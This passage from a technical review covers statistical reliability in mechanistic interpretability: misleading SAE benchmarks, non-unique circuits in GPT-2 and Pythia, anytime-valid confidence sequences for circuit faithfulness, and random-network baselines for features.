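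A repeatable score can also measure the wrong thing. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and compared their benchmark scores with how well they had recovered those features. One benchmark, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), measures whether deleting features linked to a misleading cue makes a classifier less biased. Its rank correlation with feature recovery was +0.65 when ten features were deleted but −0.64 when 500 were. Even with ten deleted, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Another benchmark, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), had a correlation of −0.03 at the standard setting of ten.

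On a real language model, both scores fell during training when the setting was 500. An interval around such a score could have perfect coverage even though a higher score indicated a worse SAE. Chanin recommends avoiding both measures. The exact correlations deserve little weight because SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the artificial data.

### Reporting a range over methods

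A researcher who can't justify a single method can declare a set of acceptable ones before seeing the results, run them all on the same prompts, and report every estimate. For example, two replacement values, two types of component and two rules for token positions make eight methods. The report might read: "Faithfulness ranged from 62% to 104% across eight methods, each with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 2 points." To have 95% confidence that all eight intervals contain their true values, the researcher could extend each to 2.73 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the result is a circuit, the researcher can list each edge with the number of methods that found it.

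The range from 62% to 104% isn't a confidence interval. Adding prompts narrows a confidence interval, but adding a ninth method can only widen this range or leave it unchanged. The range also has no guaranteed chance of containing the right answer, because the eight methods weren't chosen at random. If several gradient methods all understate an effect, their results may agree closely and all be wrong. For the same reason, finding a positive effect with seven of the eight methods doesn't mean the effect has an 87.5% probability of being positive.

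The range is still informative if readers can see how the researcher chose the set of methods. Someone who tries 30 methods and reports only the eight that agree will get a misleadingly narrow range. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to say when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. Sheng and Fu also want them to state the rule for ties and the random baseline. For feature scores, the checklist from van der Ben and colleagues includes the text collection, the number of draws and at least one measure of stability. Researchers who report a guaranteed interval for faithfulness also need to disclose their choice of ablation, because the guarantee applies only to that choice.

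### When a different method asks a different question

One objection to such a range is that it combines answers to different questions, a point Miller and colleagues make about their own results. A researcher should replace activations with zeros if the IOI circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if the question is only how the model chooses between Mary and John. The two circuits should differ, and the difference isn't an error in either. Méloux and colleagues likewise say that changing the noise amplitude changes the experimental question.

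The objection holds for many of these choices, but not all. A useful test is whether two methods would still disagree with unlimited prompts and computing power. If they would, the next question is whether anyone would want to know both answers.

| Choice | Does it change the question? | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompt, replacement value or noise amplitude | Yes | A separate result for each, with its own interval |
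| Mean or median effect | Yes | The one that the claim refers to |
| Exact patching, EAP or EAP-IG | No, if all stand in for the same patch | The error of the fast method, measured against exact patching on some prompts |
| Type of graph, or number of edges kept | Yes | Results for several types or sizes |
| Order of tied heads, or draw of example texts | No | An average over random draws, with a standard error |

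An ordinary standard error is valid in the last row because the researcher draws the orders or examples at random from a known distribution.

The objection holds only if the claim specifies which question it answers. If a paper says only that a circuit "performs IOI", a low score under any reasonable ablation counts against the claim. If the paper instead claims that the circuit chooses between two names once the model is set to output a name, zero ablation is the wrong test. But the authors need to narrow the claim before seeing the scores, since otherwise they could dismiss any unfavourable result as answering a different question.

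## If two discovered circuits differ, are there two mechanisms?

Two circuits for the same task can share few edges and still pass the same faithfulness test. This can happen even with a fixed method and unlimited prompts, because a network may have more than one route to the same answer.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a small network has two routes, A and B, from the prompt to the output. Each carries a signal of 1 on clean prompts and 0 on counterfactual ones, and the last component computes

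logit difference = 3 × max(A, B).

The full network's logit difference is 3 on clean prompts and 0 on counterfactual ones. A circuit with only route A also gives 3, since max(1, 0) = 1, so its faithfulness is 100%. A circuit with only route B is also 100% faithful, and the Jaccard index between the two circuits is 0.

If either of two routes is enough on its own, an algorithm that deletes every unnecessary edge will delete the route it tests first. It must then keep the other, because deleting both would lower the logit difference to 0. The circuit it returns therefore depends on the order of testing, which has nothing to do with how the network works.

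Testing more prompts won't show which circuit is right. If each circuit has a faithfulness of 98% ± 2% on 100 prompts, using 10,000 would narrow both intervals to 98% ± 0.2% without giving any reason to prefer A to B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination, meaning that several causes are each enough to produce the behaviour, and recommends more targeted interventions. Here, patching A alone or B alone changes nothing, while patching both lowers the logit difference by 3. These results support a single description in which either route is enough, and each circuit includes only one of the two routes.

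### Every explanation of a tiny network

Listing every circuit is possible in a very small network, though not in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 reproduced the network's answers perfectly.

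They also looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of about 536 each. In a second search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could implement them. A placement passed if swapping internal values between inputs always had the effect the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had placements that passed, 159 in total.

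As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

Some of these explanations differ only slightly. One XOR circuit had 24 interpretations, and in some a neuron computes "not both inputs" while in others the same neuron computes "neither input". The neuron's activation has three levels, so the function it computes depends on which levels count as true. Other interpretations disagree only about a combination of neuron values that never occurs. The total of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of substantially different algorithms, but it still shows that these tests can't single one out.

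### Low overlap in GPT-2

Researchers can search a language model for a second circuit by penalising the edges in the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this for the IOI task in GPT-2, setting every edge outside the circuit to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 0.04, while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

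But GPT-2 differs somewhat from the two-route network, where removing route A leaves route B working. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit's edges from GPT-2, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either some of the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit.

Chen and colleagues' other results also suggest a small common core. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits from repeated searches, but those 11 alone gave the right answer on over 90% of prompts, and three of them gave it on 87%. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three aren't essential. When they banned all three, the search failed on the full set of prompts but found good circuits for each name order separately.

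The three edges form a chain through head 7 in layer 10. Wang and colleagues found that this head normally lowers the logits of the names it attends to. In isolation, it could solve the task by lowering the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once. That method would give the right answer, but the full model may not rely on it.

A stricter test leaves fewer acceptable circuits. With another search method, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.06 when the search rewarded only predicting the right name, and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every token.

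Groups of neurons can be interchangeable too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) used two-step questions, such as going from The Lion King to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons, patched in their activations from a question about the first step alone, and tested all 4,096 subsets. Patching the full group usually made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as "Simba". Where it did, two subsets with no neurons in common could each have the same effect in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for a second and 7 of 8 for a third. A claim that the 12 neurons control the answer would be true in such cases, but other groups of neurons would control it too.

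### Circuits for rare and common words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different do different things. In their main task, the model has to copy a word. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. This rule is the same in all five conditions. Four conditions each use words from one frequency band, from rare to common in the model's training data, and the fifth mixes the bands. The team ran Conmy and colleagues' algorithm on three datasets per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

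The circuits' edges suggested specialisation. In each model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The difference in the Jaccard index was only 0.013 to 0.032, but its 95% interval excluded zero in every model. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger.

A transfer test runs a circuit found under one condition on prompts from another. On average, circuits were only 2 or 3 percentage points more accurate on the band they were found on than on the others. In the largest model, accuracy was 88% on the circuits' own band and 86% on the others.

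These averages hide an asymmetry between common and rare words. In the largest model, circuits for the two bands of more common words scored 72% on the two rarer bands, whose own circuits scored about 83%. Circuits for rarer words lost nothing when tested on more common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words are bigger and contain most of the smaller ones. Results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, support that explanation. The circuits for rarer words weren't consistently bigger on that task, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

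Edges found in at least three of the five conditions formed a shared core. In the models above 70 million parameters, this core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of that accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also added each band's "specific" edges to the all-five core. The resulting accuracy gains on the other bands were 81% to 97% as large as the gain on the band's own prompts. They define these edges as unique to one band, but the gains equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuits. The added edges therefore probably included some that several bands share, which would make the gains on other bands less surprising.

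Another test, an interchange intervention, didn't use the circuits. It took the residual stream at the final position from the model's run on one prompt and inserted it into the run on another. In the models above 70 million parameters, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band. But the intervention worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. Two different mechanisms would also pass this test if they stored their answers in the same format.

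### Could the tests have found a difference?

As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on two rules, which were to copy from the prompt after one opening token and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that copying relied on attention heads and that table lookup relied on MLP blocks. When they ran the same circuit analysis, circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules did not. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms as distinct as these, though two mechanisms in an ordinary language model might be more alike.

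The transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they come from only three sets of data. The test found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in every model.

Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this advantage an artefact of the replacement activations, because it disappeared when they used zeros instead. But in the three largest models the circuits barely worked with zeros, so there was little performance left to compare. With average activations, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, but in those three models it was about 5 to 7 points, larger than before. There is good evidence that the bands share most of their computation, but a small difference is still possible.

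A non-significant result is not enough to show that two circuits are equivalent. A researcher could decide in advance how large an advantage would matter, say 5 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the advantage lies between −5 and 5.

### Edge-level and source-level tests

The circuit accuracies for the copying task come from edge-level tests, which give clean activations only to the selected edges. A source-level test keeps every outgoing edge from any component with at least one selected edge. If a head feeds 50 later components and the circuit includes two of those connections, a source-level test keeps all 50.

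For the edges found in all five conditions in Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. The 85-point gap is possible only because the shared edges leave out so much of the full Pythia-1.4B circuits. Those circuits already scored 88% at edge level, so they could gain at most 12 points.

A source-level test works for checking whether a set of heads is enough for a task. It is a poor way to compare circuits edge by edge, because it restores many of the edges that differ between them.

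### Circuits that don't transfer

Different circuits sometimes reflect different mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants. They tested each circuit on the other variant in its pair, and counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than that variant's own circuit by more than the bootstrap noise. Circuits transferred both ways in 43 pairs, one way in 86 and neither way in 7.

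One task asks which object is in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Overlap was a poor guide to transfer:

| Circuits compared | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues: different word bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | 86% accuracy, against 88% on own band |
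| Bayat Makou and colleagues: different rules, small transformers | 0.21 | 58% accuracy, against 99.9% on own rule |
| Rai and colleagues: 43 pairs | 0.54 (median) | Both ways |
| Rai and colleagues: 86 pairs | 0.55 (median) | One way |
| Rai and colleagues: 7 pairs | 0.45 (median) | Neither way |

Successful transfer doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism, either, because a circuit broad enough to contain two mechanisms will transfer to both tasks. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for addition failed on the box task (faithfulness −0.17) and a circuit for the box task failed on addition (0.12). When they ran discovery on an equal mixture of the two tasks, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits.

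### Unreliable findings or interchangeable descriptions?

Low overlap between repeated analyses could mean that circuit findings are unreliable because they depend on the sample. It could also mean that discovery picks from a set of interchangeable descriptions, as Bayat Makou and colleagues argue. Collecting more data would help separate these explanations. If sampling noise causes the differences, the circuits should converge. If the circuits are interchangeable, their overlap should level off below 1 while each one remains faithful and transfers. In the two-route network, the mean Jaccard index would stay near 0.5 if tiny differences between datasets decided which route survived.

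The copying results fit the second explanation better. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band, yet the circuits did as well on each other's test prompts as on their own. This supports the claim that each circuit is enough for the task, but not the claim that a particular edge is part of the mechanism, because another extraction may omit that edge. It also doesn't mean that the model has complete spare routes, since removing a circuit's edges reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to 0.44% for the other six.

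If discovered circuits differ only because of noise, the frequency with which each edge is selected is a reasonable error bar, but estimating it takes many repetitions. An edge found in all of 3 extractions has a 95% interval of 29% to 100% for its true frequency, while an edge found in all of 20 has an interval of 83% to 100%.

Selection frequencies don't show which edges occur together. If routes A and B are interchangeable, each would appear in about half the extractions, but never together. Two edges selected independently at the same frequencies would appear together about a quarter of the time. Researchers should therefore also report which edges replace one another.

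Researchers can also report uncertainty in what the circuits do, by giving a functional core and an error bar on its accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges found in most extractions. This worked for copying, but it would fail in a network with three interchangeable routes, each found a third of the time, because the core would contain none of them. The core therefore needs its own edge-level test on new prompts. Researchers might then write, "The core reproduces 97% ± 2% of the full circuits' accuracy, and another 40 edges appear in only some extractions."

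## Can a circuit's faithfulness be given a guaranteed confidence interval?

A figure such as 97% ± 2% is useful only if the interval has its stated coverage. The usual formula of 1.96 standard errors can fail badly when most scores are close to 100%. Suppose a circuit reproduces the model perfectly on 98% of prompts and fails completely on the rest. A test on 50 prompts has a 36% chance of including no failures, in which case the standard error is zero and the 95% interval is 100% ± 0, which excludes the true average of 98%. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals that keep their coverage at any sample size, even if the researcher checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good enough.

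### A bounded score and a declared population

The guarantee requires a score that always lies between 0 and 1. For patching, Asiaee uses the recovery

Δ = (g_patch − g_corr) / (g_clean − g_corr),

and replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Here g is the logit difference on the clean prompt, on the counterfactual prompt, or in a patched run in which the model gets the counterfactual prompt but the circuit's heads take their clean values. If the three logit differences are 3.5, 0.1 and 3.3, recovery is 3.2/3.4, or 0.94.

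The researcher then declares two distributions, D for the inputs and Π for the interventions. The estimand is the mean score over both:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π.

For a fixed circuit, X is a pair of prompts, Y is the recovery, and Π contains only one intervention, restoring the circuit's heads. Other claims need a distribution over many interventions. For example, to test whether a simplified network behaves like the original, a researcher might swap randomly chosen neurons in both and record whether their outputs disagree. The mean of Y, θ, is then the rate of disagreement, and fidelity is F = 1 − θ.

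### The Hoeffding interval

If the researcher fixes the number of independent runs n in advance, an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives the interval

mean score ± √(log(2/δ) / 2n),

where log is the natural logarithm and δ is the permitted error rate, 0.05 for a 95% interval. Rearranging the formula gives the number of runs needed for a half-width of ε:

n ≥ log(2/δ) / 2ε².

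A half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 3.689/0.005, or 738 runs. In the example with 50 perfect scores, the half-width is 0.19, so the interval extends from 0.81 to 1 and includes the true value of 0.98.

The Hoeffding interval is valid for any distribution of scores between 0 and 1, including one split evenly between 0s and 1s. Its formula doesn't use the scores' variance, so the interval is much wider than necessary when the scores are all similar.

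### Checking the results as they arrive

Researchers often check the running average after 100 prompts, then after 200, and stop once the result seems clear. Any confidence interval designed for a fixed number of prompts then loses its guaranteed coverage. The average fluctuates as data come in, and each check is another chance to stop when it is unusually high or low.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, simulates the problem using trials of a reading app that has no effect. The researchers test for a difference after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stop at the first result with p < 0.05. They wrongly find an effect in 19.5% of trials within the first ten tests and in 37.6% within a hundred. A single test at the end wrongly finds one in 5.1%. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) notes that the error rate can reach 100% if the sample size has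 no limit.

Circuit evaluations have the same problem. Suppose a circuit's true recovery is exactly 0.90, and a researcher adds ten prompts at a time until an ordinary 95% interval lies entirely above 0.90. If the simulation's error rate roughly holds here and half the errors are on the high side, the researcher will get such an interval within a hundred checks about 19% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single check.

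A confidence sequence fixes this by requiring all the intervals to be right at once. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on for which

P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

If every interval in the series contains θ, then so does the one at which the researcher stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

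The simplest construction divides the 5% error rate, δ, among all possible sample sizes. Asiaee gives sample size n a share of δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The interval after n runs is then the Hoeffding interval with δₙ in place of δ. After 738 runs, its half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and reaching 0.05 takes 4,172 runs. Better constructions give narrower intervals. Howard and colleagues found one that stayed within twice the width of an ordinary fixed-sample interval over a very wide range of sample sizes.

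### Betting against each candidate mean

Asiaee's narrower intervals come from a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*. For each candidate mean m between 0 and 1, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on every score before seeing it. After n runs the capital is

Kₙ(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(B₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m)),

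where Bₜ is the score on run t and λₜ is the size of the bet. A positive bet wins when the score is above m, and a negative bet wins when it is below. If the true mean is m, then Bₜ − m averages zero and the game is fair, so no betting strategy makes money on average. A gambler who gets rich is therefore evidence that the mean is not m.

The 95% confidence sequence contains every m for which the capital has stayed below 1/0.05, or 20. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average capital in a fair game still can't rise above its starting value of 1, so the gambler can reach 20 in at most one game in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, covers the whole game, so the researcher can check at any time.

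Suppose the candidate mean is 0.90, the gambler always bets 0.5, and the first four scores are 1.00, 0.95, 0.60 and 1.00:

| Score | Multiply the capital by | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 0.95 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 1.025 | 1.076 |
| 0.60 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.850 | 0.915 |
| 1.00 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.050 | 0.961 |

The capital is far below 20, so the interval still includes 0.90. If every later score were 0.97, the capital would grow by 3.5% per run and pass 20 after about 90 more runs, at which point the interval would exclude 0.90.

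The betting method accounts for variance because the gambler's capital grows more slowly when scores vary. If every score is 0.95, a gambler who always bets 0.5 against a mean of 0.90 has capital above 20 after 122 runs. If the scores are 1 on 95% of prompts and 0 on the rest, the mean is the same, but the gambler typically needs about 180 runs. The Hoeffding sequence needs about 4,172 runs in both cases. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the Hoeffding interval is a special case of betting that multiplies the capital less effectively.

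Asiaee's gambler starts with a bet of zero, adjusts it after each score, and never bets more than 0.5 in either direction. With this cap, the capital against a mean of 0.90 takes at least 62 runs to reach 20, because even a perfect score of 1 increases it by at most 5%. In Asiaee's experiments, comparing a network with an identical copy took 64 runs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas permit bets of almost 1/m, which would lower the minimum to 29 runs, but a single score of 0 would then wipe out nearly all the capital.

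A researcher who can commit to a sample size shouldn't use a confidence sequence, because the freedom to stop at any time reduces statistical power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* also simulated trials of a reading app with a small real effect. A sequential method related to betting had detected the effect in 21% of trials by the time each group reached 200 pupils. An ordinary test planned for that sample size would have detected it in 52%.

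### Certified circuits for IOI

Asiaee tested five sets of heads in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with 2,000 runs for each. Their mean recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. The intervals around these means had a half-width of about 0.070 with the Hoeffding sequence and about 0.005 with the betting sequence. A circuit is certified at 0.90 once the lower end of its interval reaches 0.90. The table shows how many runs this took with the betting sequence.

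| Heads restored | Mean recovery | Runs to certify 0.90 | Runs to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

For the 13-head circuit, the Hoeffding sequence needed 1,875 runs to certify 0.90 and had not certified 0.95 after 2,000. A betting sequence provides the guarantee in few enough runs for routine use.

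But a certificate doesn't help a researcher choose between circuits. A circuit of three heads received the 0.90 certificate after 110 runs, and one of thirteen heads received it after 102. After 2,000 runs, their faithfulness intervals are roughly 0.959 to 0.969 and 0.967 to 0.977. These overlap slightly, and even if the extra ten heads help, they add only about 0.008.

The three heads' recovery is high partly because the test pastes in their outputs from the clean run, which already include the results of earlier heads' work. The three are among the heads that copy the answer to the output, and the earlier heads determine which name they copy. A recovery of 0.964 means that the three heads' clean outputs carry most of the information needed for the answer, but it doesn't mean that these heads could work out the answer by themselves.

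These recoveries also aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%, because their test ablates the rest of the model, while a recovery test leaves it free to respond to the restored heads. The confidence sequence would work equally well for an ablation test if the score had fixed limits.

### The same network under stronger interventions

Asiaee's other experiments simplified a hidden layer of 512 units in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The layer was simplified in several ways, such as deleting the units whose activations varied least or merging units into a smaller set. Each test used two images. Every remaining unit had a probability p of taking its value from the second image instead of the first, and the score recorded whether the original and simplified networks still predicted the same digit.

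| Simplification | Units kept | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Fidelity at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the least variable units | 256 | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merge units | 256 | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Delete random units | 256 | 0.954 | 0.521 |
| Merge units | 64 | 0.929 | 0.462 |
| Delete the least variable units | 64 | 0.633 | 0.364 |

The swap probability p is part of the distribution Π, so each column estimates a different quantity, and readers need to know p to interpret "certified at 0.90". With 256 units, a p of 0.1 swaps about 26 of them and a p of 0.5 swaps about 128. The network in the first row received a 0.90 certificate after only 64 runs at p = 0.1, but no simplified network received one at p = 0.5.

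Comparing the network with an identical copy also took 64 runs, so at this threshold the certificate couldn't distinguish a layer with half its units deleted from the intact one. At a threshold of 0.95 it could, because the layer with deleted units took 252 runs and the intact one took 125.

The choice of score also mattered more under stronger interventions. When p was 0.2 or less, the intervals for three scores overlapped. At p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 if the score checked only whether the predicted digits matched, and 0.578 if it compared the predicted probabilities. Their intervals did not overlap.

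### Looking for failures without biasing the estimate

A researcher who finds a type of intervention that breaks the explanation will want to try more like it. The average score would then be too low for the declared distribution, since it would contain too many hard cases. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each result a weight of

w = Π(I) / q(I),

the probability of the intervention under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the distribution the researcher actually used. To keep the weights from becoming huge, Asiaee draws a share 1 − α of the interventions from Π and only a share α from the researcher's own choice, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α).

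For example, suppose 10% of the interventions in Π are hard, the explanation fails on half of those, and it never fails on the others. The true failure rate is 5%. If α is 0.3 and the researcher's own choices are all hard, then 37% of the runs are hard and the unweighted failure rate is 18.5%. Weighting each hard run by 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, brings the estimate back to 5% (0.27 × 18.5%). The researcher can change the sampling distribution after every run, as long as they do so before the next run is scored.

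In practice, this saved no runs. Asiaee compared ordinary sampling with a version that concentrated on units involved in earlier failures, using five random seeds for each. Showing that a poor simplification had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 88 runs with ordinary sampling and 118 with the failure-seeking version. Certifying a good one at 0.90 took medians of 1,217 and 3,800 runs, respectively. The failure-seeking version may still be useful for collecting examples of failures.

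Asiaee's theorem also has limited use for a fixed circuit. It lets a researcher choose interventions adaptively but still requires inputs drawn at random from D, and a fixed circuit has only one intervention. A researcher who wanted to concentrate on difficult prompts would have to weight the prompts instead, which the same mathematics would allow if the prompts' probabilities under D were known.

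### Comparing and scanning

A researcher can compare two explanations by running both on the same inputs and interventions and building a confidence sequence for the mean difference in their scores. In the digit network at p = 0.5, merging units and deleting random ones differed in fidelity by 0.033 when each method kept 256 units. The Hoeffding half-width was 0.067, so the difference could have been zero, but the betting half-width of 0.016 was small enough to rule that out.

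The guarantee covers one claim chosen in advance. A researcher who scans K components and reports the best needs a correction. The simplest is Bonferroni's, which gives each component an error rate of δ/K. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, this raises the Hoeffding requirement for a half-width of 0.05 from 738 runs per head to 1,732. With betting, the capital must reach 2,880 instead of 20. Less demanding corrections limit the share of false discoveries. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines one of these with sequential tests of SAE features.

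### Failures that a good average can hide

A certificate covers the mean, and a circuit with a mean recovery of 0.95 could still fail completely on one prompt in 20. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such prompts by comparing the published IOI circuit with the full model on a million prompt pairs. They measured the difference in next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The mean was 0.59, but the worst case was 8.83. In one bad case, Steven gives Alicia a kiss. The full model correctly names Alicia as the recipient, but the circuit strongly favours Steven.

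Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that components outside the circuit matter in romantic contexts. The dataset had only eight objects for people to give each other, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the circuit could do badly on others. A certificate for prompts with these eight objects provides no guarantee for prompts with other objects, however many runs it used.

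Researchers can put a guaranteed limit on bad cases as well as on the mean. If they draw 59 independent prompt pairs, they can report with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all pairs have a divergence no larger than the largest in the sample. A tighter limit takes more data, such as 1,282 pairs if they use roughly the 96th percentile of the sample instead of its maximum. They can also score each prompt 1 if the circuit is acceptably close to the model and 0 otherwise, then use Asiaee's method to certify the share of acceptable prompts.

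### What clipping removes

Clipping recoveries to the range from 0 to 1 can change the result considerably. If recovery is 1 on 95% of prompts and −10 on the rest, the mean is 0.45 before clipping and 0.95 after. Clipping also hides overshooting. If a circuit favors the right name one and a half times as strongly as the full model does on every prompt, its clipped recovery is exactly 1. This matters for IOI, because Miller and colleagues found a median faithfulness well above 100% when they ablated edges. Asiaee argues that clipping is often acceptable because extreme values can come from unnatural interventions, but readers can judge that only if the researcher reports how many scores were clipped and in which direction.

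A clipped mean recovery also isn't the same quantity as Hanna and colleagues' faithfulness, which divides one average by another. To certify that their ratio is at least 0.90, a researcher could compute for each prompt

(g_circuit − g_corr) − 0.9 × (g_clean − g_corr).

If the average clean logit difference is higher than the average counterfactual one, the mean of this quantity is at least zero exactly when the ratio is at least 0.90. The researcher would still need bounds on the logit differences, but would no longer divide by a gap that is close to zero on some prompts.

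### Estimation without identification

Asiaee states that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. A guaranteed interval for the score doesn't mean the researcher has found the mechanism, or that a second search would find the same edges. Anani and colleagues certify the stability of the edges instead, but their method provides no interval for faithfulness.

In the invented network with two interchangeable routes, circuits A and B share no edges, yet each would receive a 0.90 certificate after about 64 runs.

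## How can a real circuit or feature be told from a chance finding?

A circuit's faithfulness score can have a narrow, valid confidence interval and still be no higher than a random circuit's. To rule that out, a researcher needs to know what results the same analysis gives when there is nothing to find.

In a famous 2009 neuroscience study, a team put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested a great many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared, by chance, to respond to the people's emotions.

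*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces this effect in BERT, a 2018 language model, with its weights randomized. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. (The p-value here is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there is no real one.) After correcting for the number of tests, these correlations would probably no longer be significant.

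Even after a correction, a result can beat chance without reflecting anything the network learned. Simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of 1,000 reviews from any layer of the trained BERT far better than by guessing, but not significantly better than classifiers trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Presumably words like "terrible" are informative at the input, and much of that information survives random layers.

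The paper therefore argues that researchers should test findings against an explicit alternative account of the computation, such as "a random network would do as well", instead of against pure guessing. They run the whole method on B null networks and compute

p = (1 + number of null networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 null networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048.

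The choice of null network determines what the test can show. Randomising all the weights tests whether training made any difference. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the later layers tests what those layers add. When classifiers predicted the location of places from their names in Pythia-160M, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Those layers evidently learned something about geography, but comparing them with guessing would have overstated how much, because the embeddings already contained some of the information.

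### Readable features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, which checks them against marked words in a text.

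Trained and random networks had similar scores in the larger models, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word in the trained model's input a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests why random networks score so well. A random transformer still receives the same vector each time a word appears, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to that one word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas in random ones the features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, a difference that the average score didn't detect.

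A high average score, even with a narrow confidence interval, is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. But the result doesn't show that SAE features in trained models are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues say they don't claim this. The random networks' features aren't mistakes either, since a feature described as responding to "the" may really do so.

### Five tests for a circuit

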